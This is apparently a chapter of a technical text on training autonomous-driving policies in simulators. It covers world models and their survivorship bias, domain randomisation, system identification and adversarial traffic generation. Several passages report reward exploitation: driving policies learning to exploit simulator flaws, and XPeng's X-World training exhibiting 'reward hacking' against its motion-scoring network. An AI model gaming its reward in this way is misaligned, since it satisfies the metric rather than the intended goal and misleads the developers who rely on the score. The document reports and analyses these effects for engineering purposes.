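*X-World 1.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes one such system. It generates video for seven cameras at once. Its inputs include the car's speed and the curvature of its path, the positions of other road users, lane geometry, the colours of traffic lights and a text description of the weather. It works on blocks of eight frames and keeps the opening of the drive and the most recent frames as memory.

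Generating video is slow. On a machine with four accelerator chips running twelve drives in parallel, X-World produces about 1.3 sets of camera images per second. At that rate, a billion steps would take almost 25 years, while GPUDrive can simulate as many in under 17 minutes. Developers therefore tend to train a policy by imitation first and use the world model only to refine it.

World models also differ in how they control the traffic. In X-World, the developers specify the paths of other road users separately and the network draws the road users, so a policy could still exploit scripted traffic even if the images look realistic. Other world models predict how road users will move, and these models depend most heavily on what happened in the recordings.

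### Recordings in which danger ends well

Recorded drives contain very few crashes. When something dangerous happens, somebody usually brakes in time, so a network trained on the recordings learns that dangerous moments end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls this survivorship bias.

The researchers measured the bias with dashcam footage of 100 real accidents involving the car that carried the camera. They gave each world model a single frame from shortly before the crash and the car's actual path, and the model had to predict how the other road users would move. People then checked each generated video for a collision. A faithful model should have produced one in nearly every video that started half a second before impact.

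They compared two existing models, Vista and GEM, with a "neutral" model of their own. They also tested all three on 50 uneventful clips from the same accident dataset to see how often the models generated a collision where none had occurred.

| | Vista | GEM | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision generated, real crash 0.5 s away | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Collision generated, uneventful clip | 2% | 2% | 8% |

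When Vista and GEM avoided the crash, it was most often because the simulated car departed from its commanded path, for example by stopping. In other videos, the vehicle ahead kept pace with the car so that the gap never closed, or the whole scene froze. Together these account for nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes for each model. In the remaining crash-free videos, another road user changed course or faded away. In one Vista video, a side collision was avoided because a van disappeared.

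A single frame does not directly show how fast other vehicles are moving, so even a good model would sometimes predict the wrong outcome. The neutral model also had an advantage because it had trained on other footage from the same accident dataset. Neither factor explains a gap of more than 70 percentage points, especially since the neutral model rarely generated crashes in uneventful footage of the same kind.

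Suppose a policy loses 20 points for a collision and, when no collision follows, earns 3 points more for driving on than for braking. In the half second before a real crash, a policy trained in Vista would lose an average of 1.8 points (9 per cent of 20) for driving on. That is less than it would gain on average, so it would learn to drive on. In the neutral model, it would lose an average of 17.2 points and learn to brake.

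Developers could raise the crash penalty to 40 points. The average loss in Vista would then be 3.6, and braking would be the better choice. But this would also double the penalty for false alarms, so the important measure is how much more often a model generates a crash before a real one than in an uneventful clip. That ratio is about 4.5 for Vista and about 11 for the neutral model.

Half a second is also too late for many decisions. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres in that time but needs more than 6 to stop, even if it brakes at 8 m/s² without delay. The policy therefore has to learn from predictions that start earlier, but Vista and GEM generate even fewer of the crashes when they start further from the impact.

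### Training the neutral model

The Wisconsin researchers started from Stable Video Diffusion, a general-purpose video generator. They trained it on 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, and 7,939 clips from the accident dataset MM-AU. Of the MM-AU clips, 6,194 contain a crash, so about 40 per cent of all the clips do. Dashcams don't record the car's path precisely, so the researchers estimated it from the images in the accident videos.

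More crash videos alone might not be enough, because the vehicle about to hit the car often covers only a small part of the image. Ordinary training weights every part equally, and the background dominates. The researchers therefore gave extra weight to areas inside the boxes around other road users:

weight = 1 + q × box value.

The box value is larger in areas that the boxes affect, and q is 1 when the boxes are available for that frame and 0 otherwise. During training the model often also received the boxes as an input, so a developer can specify where another vehicle should go. At random times it trained without them, so that it learned to predict the motion of other road users itself. The whole process took about eight days on eight graphics cards.

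The neutral model's routine videos were about as realistic as those of Vista and GEM, or better, on standard measures. The table gives its false-collision rate as 8 per cent, but that is four clips out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 19 per cent. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model generated more than one false collision.

The researchers then used the predictions to choose between driving plans. They selected 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two planners disagreed and only one succeeded. For each plan, the world model generated a video, and a reward function scored the video for safety, progress and comfort. Choosing the higher-scoring plan gave an average NAVSIM score of 63.7 with Vista and 78.3 with the neutral model. Always choosing the successful plan would have given 95.9. If the failed plans scored close to zero, random choice would have given about 48, so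 Vista did better than chance despite its bias.

### The staged pedestrian crossings

To test with real sensor data, the researchers used an electric Ford van on a controlled route in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, in February and March 2026. A human drove the van at low speed and braked for a pedestrian dummy, which the researchers pulled across its path on a wheeled cart, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle. Conditions varied between dry and snowy, and neither world model had been trained on images from the van.

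The researchers took ten moments from each of six trials, five before the dummy began to cross and five while the driver was braking for it. For each moment, the world model generated one video of the van driving on and one of it braking, and the reward function selected between them. The researchers counted the selection as correct if it matched what the human driver had done.

| Choices matching the human driver | Vista | Neutral model |
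|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing (drive on) | 100% | 90% |
| During the crossing (brake) | 30% | 100% |

Vista often kept the dummy at a constant distance when the van was supposed to be driving towards it, so driving on looked harmless. The neutral model made all three of its errors by braking early, at the last moment before the dummy moved.

The difference between the models is large, but ten moments from the same approach are not independent tests, and one kind of dummy crossing is a small sample of what pedestrians do. The researchers also never used the neutral model to control the van or train a policy. The model takes about 23 seconds to generate a 25-frame video on one graphics card, far too long for a decision during a crossing. The results support using it to compare plans and suggest that it is promising for training, but training a policy would test the model for errors far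 more thoroughly than two fixed planners do.

### What an optimistic model does to a policy

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AD-R1*, did train policies this way and found the same bias in a different kind of world model. Their model divides the space around the car into cubes 40 centimetres wide and predicts what will occupy each cube over the next three seconds, instead of predicting video. When they commanded existing models of this type to drive off the road, the models could remove an obstacle or turn grass into asphalt.

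One method creates crash data by editing nuScenes recordings. Software picks a target, such as a building, another vehicle or a point just off the road, and bends the car's recorded path towards it. The pull towards the target grows with the square of time, so the car leaves its recorded path gradually. The software then recalculates the car's surroundings along the new path. It does not simulate the impact, and the other vehicles continue as recorded. The model therefore learns from the edited data that a vehicle will still be there when the car reaches it, but not what happens after they touch. Real accident videos show the aftermath, but with less accurate information about the car's path.

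Yan and colleagues call the result an impartial world model. They also added a training penalty for placing the car off its commanded path. The penalty targets the most common fault the Wisconsin researchers found in Vista and GEM.

To refine a policy, they have it propose a group of plans for the same scene, up to 64 at a time. The world model predicts what follows from each, and the reward function penalises collisions, leaving the road and passing under structures that are too low. It then compares each plan with the rest of its group:

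advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely. An imitation term keeps the policy close to its original behaviour, as the anchors do in self-play. The policy commits to each plan in full without reacting to the predicted future, so the loop is shorter than the one X-World supports.

They started with DiffusionDrive, a planner trained by imitation, and added one component at a time.

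| Training | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 88.1 |
| Refined in an ordinary world model | 85.3 |
| With edited crash data | 89.1 |
| With better obedience to the commanded path | 89.3 |
| With a more detailed reward | 89.8 |

The second row is the most direct evidence here that an optimistic world model can harm a policy. Reinforcement learning made the planner worse, but it improved the planner once crashes were added to the world model's training data. The theorem on exploitable models describes this kind of misranking, with the world model as the simulator.

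Safety improved less than a reader might infer from the scores. According to the supplement to *AD-R1* (2026), the collision rate fell from 1.8 to 1.6 per cent. Most of the gain in the overall score came from staying on the road more reliably and making more progress. NAVSIM also scores only four-second plans, so the experiment does not show how the policy would drive when its errors could build up.

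The supplement also reports policy scores of 88.2, 89.8 and 87.4 with crashes in 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the training samples. At 50 per cent, the model detected obstacles in the car's path slightly better but predicted the rest of the scene less well, which the supplement attributes to the simplified physics of the edited crashes. The best share may therefore depend on how realistic the crashes are. The neutral model used about twice the share that worked best here, but its crashes were real.

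Some crash data seems necessary, because searching harder for bad outcomes doesn't help if a model has never learned them. *StressDream* (2026) describes steering a video model towards a chosen event by adjusting the random noise it generates video from. When the researchers steered an ordinary driving model towards collisions, its videos matched the collision description less well than random samples from a version trained on collision data.

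### Obedience, drift and misread frames

A simulator is useful for training only if the car goes where the policy sends it. If a world model steers the car away from danger by itself, the policy is rewarded for a manoeuvre it did not choose. A world model can also fail to move other road users as specified. In one test of the neutral model, the researchers specified sideways movements for vehicles and pedestrians. Vehicles made about 96 per cent of the specified change in movement and pedestrians about 84 per cent. A pedestrian who steps less far into the road than intended is easier for the car to avoid.

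Objects can also vanish or change over time. On dangerous paths, the impartial model scored 25 out of 100 on a measure of how well the predicted shapes of other road users overlapped with the correct ones, while an ordinary model scored 14. The impartial model did much better than its predecessors, but a policy trained in it still receives inaccurate information about what it might hit.

Small errors compound during long rollouts, as they do in behaviour cloning, because the world model generates new frames from its own earlier output. XPeng's developers therefore train X-World on histories it has generated, and adjust earlier frames according to the errors they cause later. They also tripled the length of the sequences used to train the model that supervises X-World.

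In *Crisp-Drive*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in a model that predicts a compact summary of the scene instead of full images. At each step, their network compares its new prediction with several earlier ones and blends them, which is intended to keep a single error from dominating. A policy trained in the model scored 84 on the CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive, almost 5 points more than the best earlier world-model method they tested. They also changed several other parts of the system, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to the blending. The test also took place in CARLA, so the score cannot show whether the model learned CARLA's artefacts.

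The reward can be wrong even when the frames are right. A program has to determine from the prediction whether the car crashed, and cubes 40 centimetres wide are too coarse to distinguish a light touch from a close pass. HUGSIM, the Gaussian-splatting simulator that Lin and colleagues used, sometimes reports false collisions because the boxes it derives for vehicles don't match their actual size, and a policy trained on those reports would learn to avoid empty space.

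Networks that evaluate video are not yet reliable enough to remove this problem. XPeng trained one to find defects in generated footage and compared it with human judges on pairs of videos from the old and new versions of X-World. Its choices matched the judges' in 20 of 28 scenes, while always choosing the new version would have matched in 17.

XPeng's developers also saw a world model exploit the network that scored it. They rewarded X-World for following the commanded motion, using a second network to estimate the car's motion from the video. Optimising that estimate alone could lead to what they call reward hacking, in which the motion score improved without a matching improvement in video quality. Training became more stable when they added a reward for visual quality and a penalty for departing from the earlier version of the model. A driving policy trained with such a scoring network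 could exploit the same kind of weakness.

Comparing plans within a group can magnify small errors. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that eight plans from their planner for the same scene differed by only 2 centimetres on average. When plans are that similar, any difference in reward comes mostly from noise in the world model. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives this noise as much weight as a real difference between safe and dangerous driving. Other planners may produce more varied plans, but developers should measure the spread before they trust the comparison.

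### Testing and training in practice

Companies use neural reconstructions and generative world models both to test driving policies and to train them. Artefacts usually do more harm in training, because the policy tends to learn to exploit any that increase its reward.

NVIDIA's open-source simulator AlpaSim is for testing policies in neural reconstructions of recorded drives, while a separate tool, AlpaGym, is intended for training them with reinforcement learning. Waymo announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It generates camera and lidar data, and Waymo presents it as a way to simulate events that its cars rarely or never encounter. A dataset of only recorded drives provides less evidence that the model's predictions are right for these events than for common ones.

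The developers of XPeng's generative world model, X-World, write that its first version already supported testing, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production for the company's VLA 2.0 driving software. The new version can also be guided by a Gaussian-splatting reconstruction, which keeps buildings and roadside objects in place while the model fills in what the recordings missed. The developers made about a million training examples in which the guide follows a different path from the target video, so that the model learns to use it from unfamiliar viewpoints. This should help with the streaks and holes of a pure reconstruction, although the filled-in parts are still guesses and may not match the real scene.

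*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) combines the two techniques in a similar way and focuses more on crashes. Xiaomi's developers produce dangerous events with CARLA, other graphics software and existing video generators. In CARLA, they disturb the policy's car or a vehicle next to it. For the generated videos, they start from 10,000 ordinary driving clips, write descriptions of hazards, check details such as reaction times and braking distances, and review the results by hand.

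These sources can introduce new artefacts. Crashes simulated in CARLA follow its physics, and a video generator trained mainly on ordinary footage may have a survivorship bias of its own. Manual reviewers should catch a van that vanishes but are less likely to notice a car that stops two metres too soon.

There is still little evidence from real vehicles. Xiaomi's developers tested a policy trained in their model on 1,000 NAVSIM scenes, and Yan and colleagues also relied on NAVSIM. Han and colleagues ran their policy on an automated guided vehicle, but at low speed.

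### Keeping rollouts close to the data

Adding crashes to a world model's training data widens the range of situations it can predict. Developers can also keep the policy in situations that the model already predicts well.

Lin and colleagues discard any rollout that goes too far from the recorded path. They start with an existing planner and vary its plans by rotating them up to 10 degrees, shortening them and adding noise. They simulate the varied plans in HUGSIM and keep the branches with the highest rewards. They use these branches to train one network to correct the planner's output and another to predict the long-term reward of each corrected plan. On the road, the system would generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted reward.

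The table gives HUGSIM scores for three planners before and after this training. The ordinary scenes come from Boston, and the training scenes came from Singapore. The dangerous scenes add vehicles that interfere with the policy's car.

| Planner | 70 ordinary scenes, before | After | 10 dangerous scenes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 22.2 | 60.9 | 4.5 | 70.4 |
| VAD | 29.3 | 61.2 | 16.0 | 74.7 |
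| LTF | 41.9 | 57.0 | 24.2 | 56.3 |

Most of the improvement came from completing more of the route. In the dangerous scenes, UniAD's route completion rose from 11 to 95 per cent, while its collision score barely changed. LTF's collision score fell from 81 to 72, although this comparison is imperfect because the original planner's drives ended much sooner.

The distance limit keeps the images reliable but prevents the policy from learning what to do after a large mistake. Lin and colleagues also discard rollouts whose reward falls below a minimum. If that removes most crashes, the network that predicts rewards will learn mainly from drives that went well, which would reintroduce survivorship bias.

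Short rollouts are another precaution, because errors have less time to build up. But a three-second rollout at 10 metres per second covers only 30 metres, so it may show that braking avoids a collision but not that the car then blocks a junction. Lin and colleagues found that longer rollouts improved driving, because the network that predicts rewards could learn from later consequences. However, they trained and tested in the same simulator, so errors that accumulated in training would also have been present in the test. Their result is a reason not to make rollouts as short as possible, but it doesn't establish what length is best for policies that will drive on real roads.

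A third precaution is to penalise the policy for going where the world model is uncertain. A common method trains several world models on the same data and measures how much their predictions disagree:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement.

The constant λ sets how strongly the policy avoids unfamiliar situations. The penalty should work well against streaks and holes, since different models are likely to fill them in differently. It should work less well against survivorship bias. If every model has learned from crash-free recordings that pedestrians get out of the way, they will all make the same wrong prediction and the penalty will be small. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues use such a penalty, so their results are not evidence for or against it.

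Developers can also avoid generated rollouts altogether. One way is to train a teacher in an abstract simulator without rendering. Another, used by Zhang and colleagues, is to train the planner to imitate the human driver while avoiding similar paths that are unsafe. They select these paths from a library of about 16,000, choosing those that lie within a metre of the human's path but fail NAVSIM's safety checks. They found at least one such path for 86 per cent of the training scenes.

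The planner never acts in a simulated world during this training, so it has far less opportunity to exploit one. The training still depends on NAVSIM's rules and replayed traffic to decide which paths are failures. On HUGSIM, which was not used in training, the planner scored 30.6, compared with 27.2 for a similar planner called DriveWAM. This gain is much smaller than those Lin and colleagues report, but it is less likely to come from exploiting NAVSIM because it was measured in a different simulator.

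## Randomising the simulator

Keeping a policy close to recorded driving limits its opportunities to exploit a simulator. Developers can also train the policy in many slightly different simulators, so behaviour that works in only some of them no longer gives it an advantage. Roboticists call this domain randomisation.

Let ξ stand for a simulator's settings, such as tyre grip, steering delay and the timing of traffic lights. Ordinary training fixes ξ and maximises the policy's value in that one simulator. Domain randomisation draws ξ from a distribution p and maximises the average value:

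maximise over π: E[J_ξ(π)], with ξ drawn from p.

Here J_ξ(π) is the value of policy π in a simulator with settings ξ. The simulator draws new settings at the start of each episode, so the training algorithm can stay the same. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) contrasts this resampling with earlier methods from robust control and robot learning, which fixed the set of simulators before training began.

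Work on the technique usually cites a 2017 paper by Josh Tobin and colleagues, who randomised rendered images to help transfer neural networks from simulation to the real world. Researchers later applied the same idea to physics. Driving clearly needed it. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 project whose policies drifted well in simulation but could not complete the manoeuvres on a physical car.

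### How many episodes need correcting

Take the earlier example of an exploit that gains 2 points where the simulator has a flaw and loses 50 where it does not. If the flaw is present in a share q of the episodes, the exploit's average gain is

2q − 50(1 − q),

which is positive only if q is greater than 50/52, or about 96 per cent. Removing the flaw from 4 per cent of episodes is therefore enough to make the exploit a losing strategy, provided the policy cannot tell which episode it is in.

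The impossible corner in Tartu has almost the same ratio of gain to loss. At the strictest reward weights, a car with unlimited grip earns about 0.08 more by taking the bend at full speed than by slowing down. With realistic grip, the car runs wide and receives a penalty of 2 for hitting the road's edge at 10 metres per second. But the weights vary between drivers. A driver with no comfort penalty and an off-road weight of 0.1 gains 0.14 from the exploit and loses only 0.2 when grip is realistic, so the simulator would need realistic grip in over 41 per cent of episodes to discourage the exploit. Sisask and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting grip in every episode and randomising only the limit.

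Correcting the flaw in just enough episodes to make the exploit unprofitable also gives a weak training signal. When the flaw is absent from 4 per cent of episodes, the exploit loses 0.08 points on average, but single outcomes vary with a standard deviation of about 10. It would take about 16,000 attempts for the average loss to equal its standard error. When the flaw is absent from 10 per cent, the average loss is 3.2 points and about 24 attempts are enough. The difference matters most in rare situations, which a policy may not meet 16,000 times.

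The objective is an average, so a policy can also score well despite rare failures. If the flaw is absent from only 3 per cent of episodes, the best policy exploits it every time, even though it does worse in those episodes. Developers could instead maximise the value in the worst simulator, but the most extreme setting in the range would then determine how the policy drives everywhere.

### When the policy can tell the simulators apart

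The calculation changes if the policy can recognise the flaw. The table assumes that the flaw is absent from 10 per cent of episodes.

| Policy | Flaw present | Flaw absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exploits | 2 | −50 | −3.2 |
| Never exploits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploits only where the flaw is present | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |

A policy that can distinguish corrected episodes from uncorrected ones learns the third strategy, however many the developers correct. It may still drive safely on a real road if it responds to the flaw itself. For example, a policy that estimates grip from the car's latest response to steering would detect that real tyres slip. The danger is that it relies on an incidental cue instead. If all the episodes with realistic grip use the same map, the policy can learn to slow down on that map and corner at impossible speeds everywhere else. Drawing each setting independently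 of the others removes such cues.

A policy with memory can also infer a hidden setting by comparing what it asked the car to do with what the car did. Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that receives the same observation on snow and on dry ground, although the same step has different results. The full state is the observation plus the hidden friction, which recent experience can help the policy infer.

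A simulator setting is harder for the policy to infer if it changes during an episode. *Flying in Clutter on Monocular RGB by Learning in 3D Radiance Fields* (2025), a study of drones, draws new control delays and noise at random intervals during each flight, so the policy does not adapt to one fixed delay.

Randomisation doesn't fix a flaw that every sampled simulator shares. The Tartu set-up varies the traffic lights' colours and timing, but the stop line is always short. The detour through the oncoming lane therefore works in every episode with a red light, which is consistent with the detour persisting despite all the other randomisation.

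Varying the length of the stop line would probably not be enough either. The policy observes the length of each line segment, so it could learn to wait at long lines and drive round short ones. Penalising entry to the junction on red in only some episodes, without letting the policy observe which, would avoid this. By the rough figures used earlier, a detour that saves a ten-second wait gains about 0.45, so a penalty of 1 would have to apply in at least 45 per cent of episodes. But there is no reason not to apply it in all of them. Randomisation is more useful for properties whose correct value is unknown or varies from car to car.

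### Choosing what to vary and by how much

Developers start by listing what the simulator might get wrong. For the vehicle, the list usually includes grip, mass, size, delays and gains. A gain is a factor that multiplies the policy's commands, so a steering gain of 0.9 turns a command of 10 degrees into 9. For a policy that drives from images, the list includes textures, lighting and the camera's field of view.

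They then choose a range for each property and decide whether to include its value in the policy's observations. The table compares these choices in four projects.

| Project | Property | Range | Visible to the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartu | Steering and acceleration gains | 0.9 to 1.1 | No |
| Tartu | Friction coefficient | 0.7 to 1.3 | No |
| Gigaflow | Throttle and steering gains | 0.8 to 1.25 | Yes |
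| Gigaflow | Maximum acceleration and speed, relative to standard | 0.67 to 1.5 | Yes |
| *TerraZero* | All four of Gigaflow's properties | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes |
| Drifting model car | Peak tyre grip | 0.3 to 0.4 | No |

The ranges for the gains are wider where the policy receives their values as input. This makes sense, because a policy that is given a sluggish car's gains can drive that car well, whereas one that isn't given them has to drive in a way that suits every car in the range.

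Even the shape of the distribution matters. A uniform draw between 0.8 and 1.25 would make 56 per cent of the cars more responsive than the standard one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues instead draw half the values from below 1 and half from above.

They also vary the roads and signals more than the cars. Red lights last between 0.3 and 10 seconds, and green ones usually between 1 and 10. The simulator removes 20 per cent of individual lights and 20 per cent of the groups at junctions, switches off every light in 20 per cent of episodes, and keeps 5 per cent of the remaining lights permanently green. The developers say this helps considerably in nuPlan, where the recorded states of lights are often wrong. Wu and colleagues hide the destination from 30 per cent of *TerraZero*'s cars, which must then keep driving sensibly along the road.

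Gigaflow never lowers its limits of 5 m/s² for braking and 4 m/s² for cornering to represent a slippery road, although tyres can supply only 2.9 m/s² when the friction coefficient is 0.3. Its policies therefore never train on roads where their normal braking fails. Neither do policies trained in Tartu's friction range of 0.7 to 1.3, which leaves out snow and ice.

Sensor errors are harder to randomise realistically. Gigaflow removes 40 per cent of the road-edge points and 50 per cent of the lane points from each car's observations, partly to save memory. If the simulator generates new errors at every step, a policy that remembers earlier observations can average them out, but a real pedestrian behind a van may stay hidden for several seconds. *TerraZero* can add noise to observations, but the noise is off by default. Sisask and colleagues say they will need to add hidden objects and detection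 errors before their policy can drive in Tartu.

To make errors last, a simulator can carry part of each one over to the next step. Zhou and colleagues disturb their car's tyre forces with

next disturbance = 0.95 × current disturbance + 0.1 × random noise.

At 100 steps per second, each disturbance takes about a fifth of a second to fade to a third of its size, long enough to push the car off its path.

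The last step is to test the policy somewhere it has not trained, such as a second simulator or a real vehicle, and adjust the ranges. Wider ranges may help if the policy fails there, while narrower ones may be better if it drives too timidly.

### The hidden gains in Tartu

The Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA when trained without hidden gains. Training with gains in the narrow range of 0.9 to 1.1 was enough for them to drive there, though still badly. Sisask and colleagues call the gains crucial, but they report the comparison in one sentence and give no scores for policies trained without them.

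A steering gain of 0.9 or 1.1 changes a car's path considerably. If a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase is commanded to hold its wheels at 10 degrees, its turning radius is 17.7 metres with the lower gain and 14.4 with the higher one. By the end of a right-angle turn, the two paths are more than 3 metres apart both forwards and sideways. A policy that issued a fixed sequence of steering commands would leave its lane, so it has to keep correcting its steering according to the car's position. This probably explains why a variation of 10 per cent prepared the policies for CARLA's steering, which differs from PufferDrive's by more than a constant factor.

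The two Tartu policies must have managed this differently. The Deep Sets network has a memory, so it could estimate the gains from how the car responded. The Transformer receives only the current state, so it can correct the car's position but cannot estimate the gains.

Gigaflow's policy receives its own gains and limits as inputs, so it doesn't have to estimate them. The developers can adapt one network to different vehicles by changing these inputs. *TerraZero* works in the same way, and its developers choose suitable values for each benchmark. However, somebody has to know the right values. If the input describes a car with responsive steering and the real steering is sluggish, the policy will steer as if the car were more responsive than it is. Hiding the settings from the policy avoids this problem but usually makes the policy more cautious.

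### Ablations on model cars

Zhou and colleagues used four kinds of randomisation to train a policy that drifts a one-tenth-scale car round bends with its wheels sliding. For an ablation, which measures the effect of removing one part of a system, they trained other policies with one kind of randomisation removed. They then ran each policy through 100 simulated figures of eight, with tyre settings that covered a much wider range than in training.

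| Randomisation in training | Success | Average tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 75% | 0.146 m |
| Without tyre properties | 73% | 0.158 m |
| Without starting position and motion | 46% | 0.233 m |
| Without disturbances to tyre forces | 80% | 0.159 m |
| Without varied paths | 73% | 0.222 m |

Only varying the starting state clearly affected the success rate. With 100 trials each, differences of 2 or 5 points could easily be chance. Varying the starting state puts the car into more situations, including ones that follow a mistake, but it doesn't correct the simulator's physics.

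The policy trained without disturbances succeeded most often in simulation, but Zhou and colleagues report that only the policy trained with all four kinds of disturbance worked on the real car. If so, success in simulation would have been a poor guide to which policy to use. They give no real-car measurements for the other policies, so it is unclear how badly those failed or how often anyone tried them.

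Even the successful policy drove less accurately on the real car than in the simulator. Its tracking error rose from 0.138 to 0.221 metres on the figure of eight and from 0.075 to 0.231 metres on a course with varying bends. Randomisation made the policy usable on the real car, but the simulator still underestimated its tracking error.

Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, measured how much randomisation reduces performance on a one-eighth-scale race car. At the start of each episode, they multiplied simulator parameters by random factors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. They trained some policies with only friction varied and others with every parameter of the vehicle model varied, including mass and weight distribution.

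More friction randomisation made the policies slower but kept them closer to the track. Randomising everything led to longer laps and more driving off the track than randomising friction alone. The researchers attribute the cautious driving to the policy's lack of memory. It could not identify which car it was driving, so it had to drive in a way that suited all of them. They chose to vary only friction, with a standard deviation of 0.02, which keeps about 95 per cent of episodes within 4 per cent of the measured value.

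The same effect appears in the tight Tartu corner. A policy that cannot detect whether the tyres' friction coefficient is 0.7 or 1.3 must stay near 5.0 metres per second to avoid sliding, which is about a quarter slower than the best tyres would allow.

In another of the race-car experiments, randomising friction did not prepare one version of the policy for whatever the simulator got wrong about sudden changes in speed. The chosen version controls how quickly the wheel speed changes, whereas this one set the wheel speed directly. With otherwise identical training, it did about as well in simulation, but on the real car it overshot the track's edge by more than 20 centimetres and could not complete ten laps without crashing.

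Evidence from other machines suggests that varying the physical properties often matters most. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) reports that success fell below 70 per cent without variation in the soil or the obstacles' properties, and to about 80 per cent without variation in the camera. These tests also took place in simulation. The order of importance could be different for a car that drives from images.

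There is less evidence on how much randomisation slows learning. Randomisation should slow it somewhat, because the policy has to handle more kinds of car and its rewards vary more for reasons it can't observe. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tuned part of their training set-up on a single map with less randomisation to work faster, but they don't report how much time each simplification saved.

### Fitting the simulator to the vehicle

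Developers can reduce the need for wide ranges by measuring the real vehicle, a process called system identification. Czechmanowski and colleagues recorded 36 minutes of an expert driving their race car, and asked for varied amounts of tyre slip so that the data would cover as much of the car's behaviour as possible. They then ran their vehicle model from recorded starting points and adjusted its parameters to minimise

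average of (simulated state − recorded state)²

over sequences of 85 measurements, or about 0.85 seconds. Matching whole sequences matters because a small error in one step can grow over the next 84.

They also modelled the delay in the steering and the motor. In their model, the wheels turn at a rate proportional to the difference between the commanded and actual angles, so they approach the commanded angle gradually. Without this part of the model, the policy steered too late on the real car. Its laps averaged 6.79 seconds, compared with 5.77 with the delay modelled, although it strayed slightly less from the track. Randomising friction did not make up for the missing delay, and the researchers conclude that randomisation cannot fully replace an accurate model.

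A simulator tuned by system identification can match every recorded drive and still be wrong about manoeuvres the driver never tried, and reinforcement learning may discover those manoeuvres. Czechmanowski and colleagues partly guard against this by limiting the policy's acceleration commands to 5 m/s², the highest acceleration in their recordings. For a road car, such a limit would be safe only if the recordings included emergency braking.

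A measured value also applies to only one vehicle at one time. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone-racing study with accurate physical models, still varies thrust, drag and inertia by 10 per cent and mass by 5 per cent, and adds a delay of up to 40 milliseconds, because no two drones fly exactly alike. Developers can combine the two methods by fitting the simulator first and then randomising narrowly around the fitted values. They can set the width of the range from repeated measurements, for example with different tyres, loads and temperatures.

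Software can also choose the ranges. In 2019 OpenAI used automatic domain randomisation to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The method regularly tests the policy with one simulator setting at the edge of its range. If the policy does well there, the range grows, and if it does badly, the range shrinks. Developers therefore don't have to guess how much variation a policy can handle at each stage of training. But the range depends on what the policy can handle in simulation, so it may not include the real vehicle's value. A method that chose the ranges with the highest simulated return would be worse, because it would favour whichever simulator was easiest to drive in or exploit.

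Real measurements can guide the choice instead. Lin and Sun describe a method by Yevgen Chebotar and colleagues that adjusts the simulator's settings until simulated and real trajectories match. For a car, this would mean letting the policy drive on a test track, updating the simulator and training again. The measurements from each round would include the manoeuvres the latest policy tends to make, which a recording of a human driver might not contain.

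Developers can't fit or randomise a property that the simulator doesn't represent. The kinematic bicycle model, for example, has no parameter for grip, so they have to add a friction limit first.

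## Generating adversarial traffic scenarios

Domain randomisation varies the simulator at random, so a rare and dangerous combination of events may hardly ever come up in training. Developers can instead search for such combinations. An adversary program controls other road users to make the driving policy fail, and the policy then trains on the scenarios the adversary found.

*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) writes this as a two-player problem:

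max over π, min over f in F: J(π, f).

Here π is the driving policy, f determines how the traffic moves, and J is the policy's average return. Minimizing over f finds the traffic in which the policy does worst, and maximizing over π trains the policy to do as well as possible in that traffic. f is restricted to F, the set of traffic behaviours that count as realistic, because otherwise the adversary could ram the policy's car in every episode.

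*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that somebody could have coped with the scenario φ:

max over π′: J(π′, φ) ≥ δ,

where π′ ranges over all possible policies and δ is the lowest acceptable return. Nobody solves these problems exactly. In practice, software finds attacks on the current policy, trains the policy on them and searches again.

### How an adversary exposes an exploit

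If a policy has learned to cut in sharply because IDM cars always brake at once, an adversary controlling the car behind only has to brake a second later, as a human driver might, to cause a crash. After enough of these crashes, cutting in sharply no longer increases the policy's expected reward.

Random variation could expose the same exploit, but more slowly. If the crash requires a short gap, a fast car and a late reaction, and each occurs independently in one episode in twenty, all three coincide in one episode in 8,000.

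An adversary that controls only traffic cannot expose every exploit. The impossible corner in Tartu, for example, works regardless of what the other cars do. An oncoming car could make the detour around the stop line dangerous, but the policy could learn to take the detour only when the lane is empty.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) demonstrates it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies it to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

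maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t being a failure.

Each s is a state of the simulated world and each a is a disturbance, such as a movement by the pedestrian. The search program picks a disturbance, and the simulator returns its probability and whether a failure has occurred. Over many attempts, reinforcement learning trains the program to favour likely sequences of disturbances that end in a crash.

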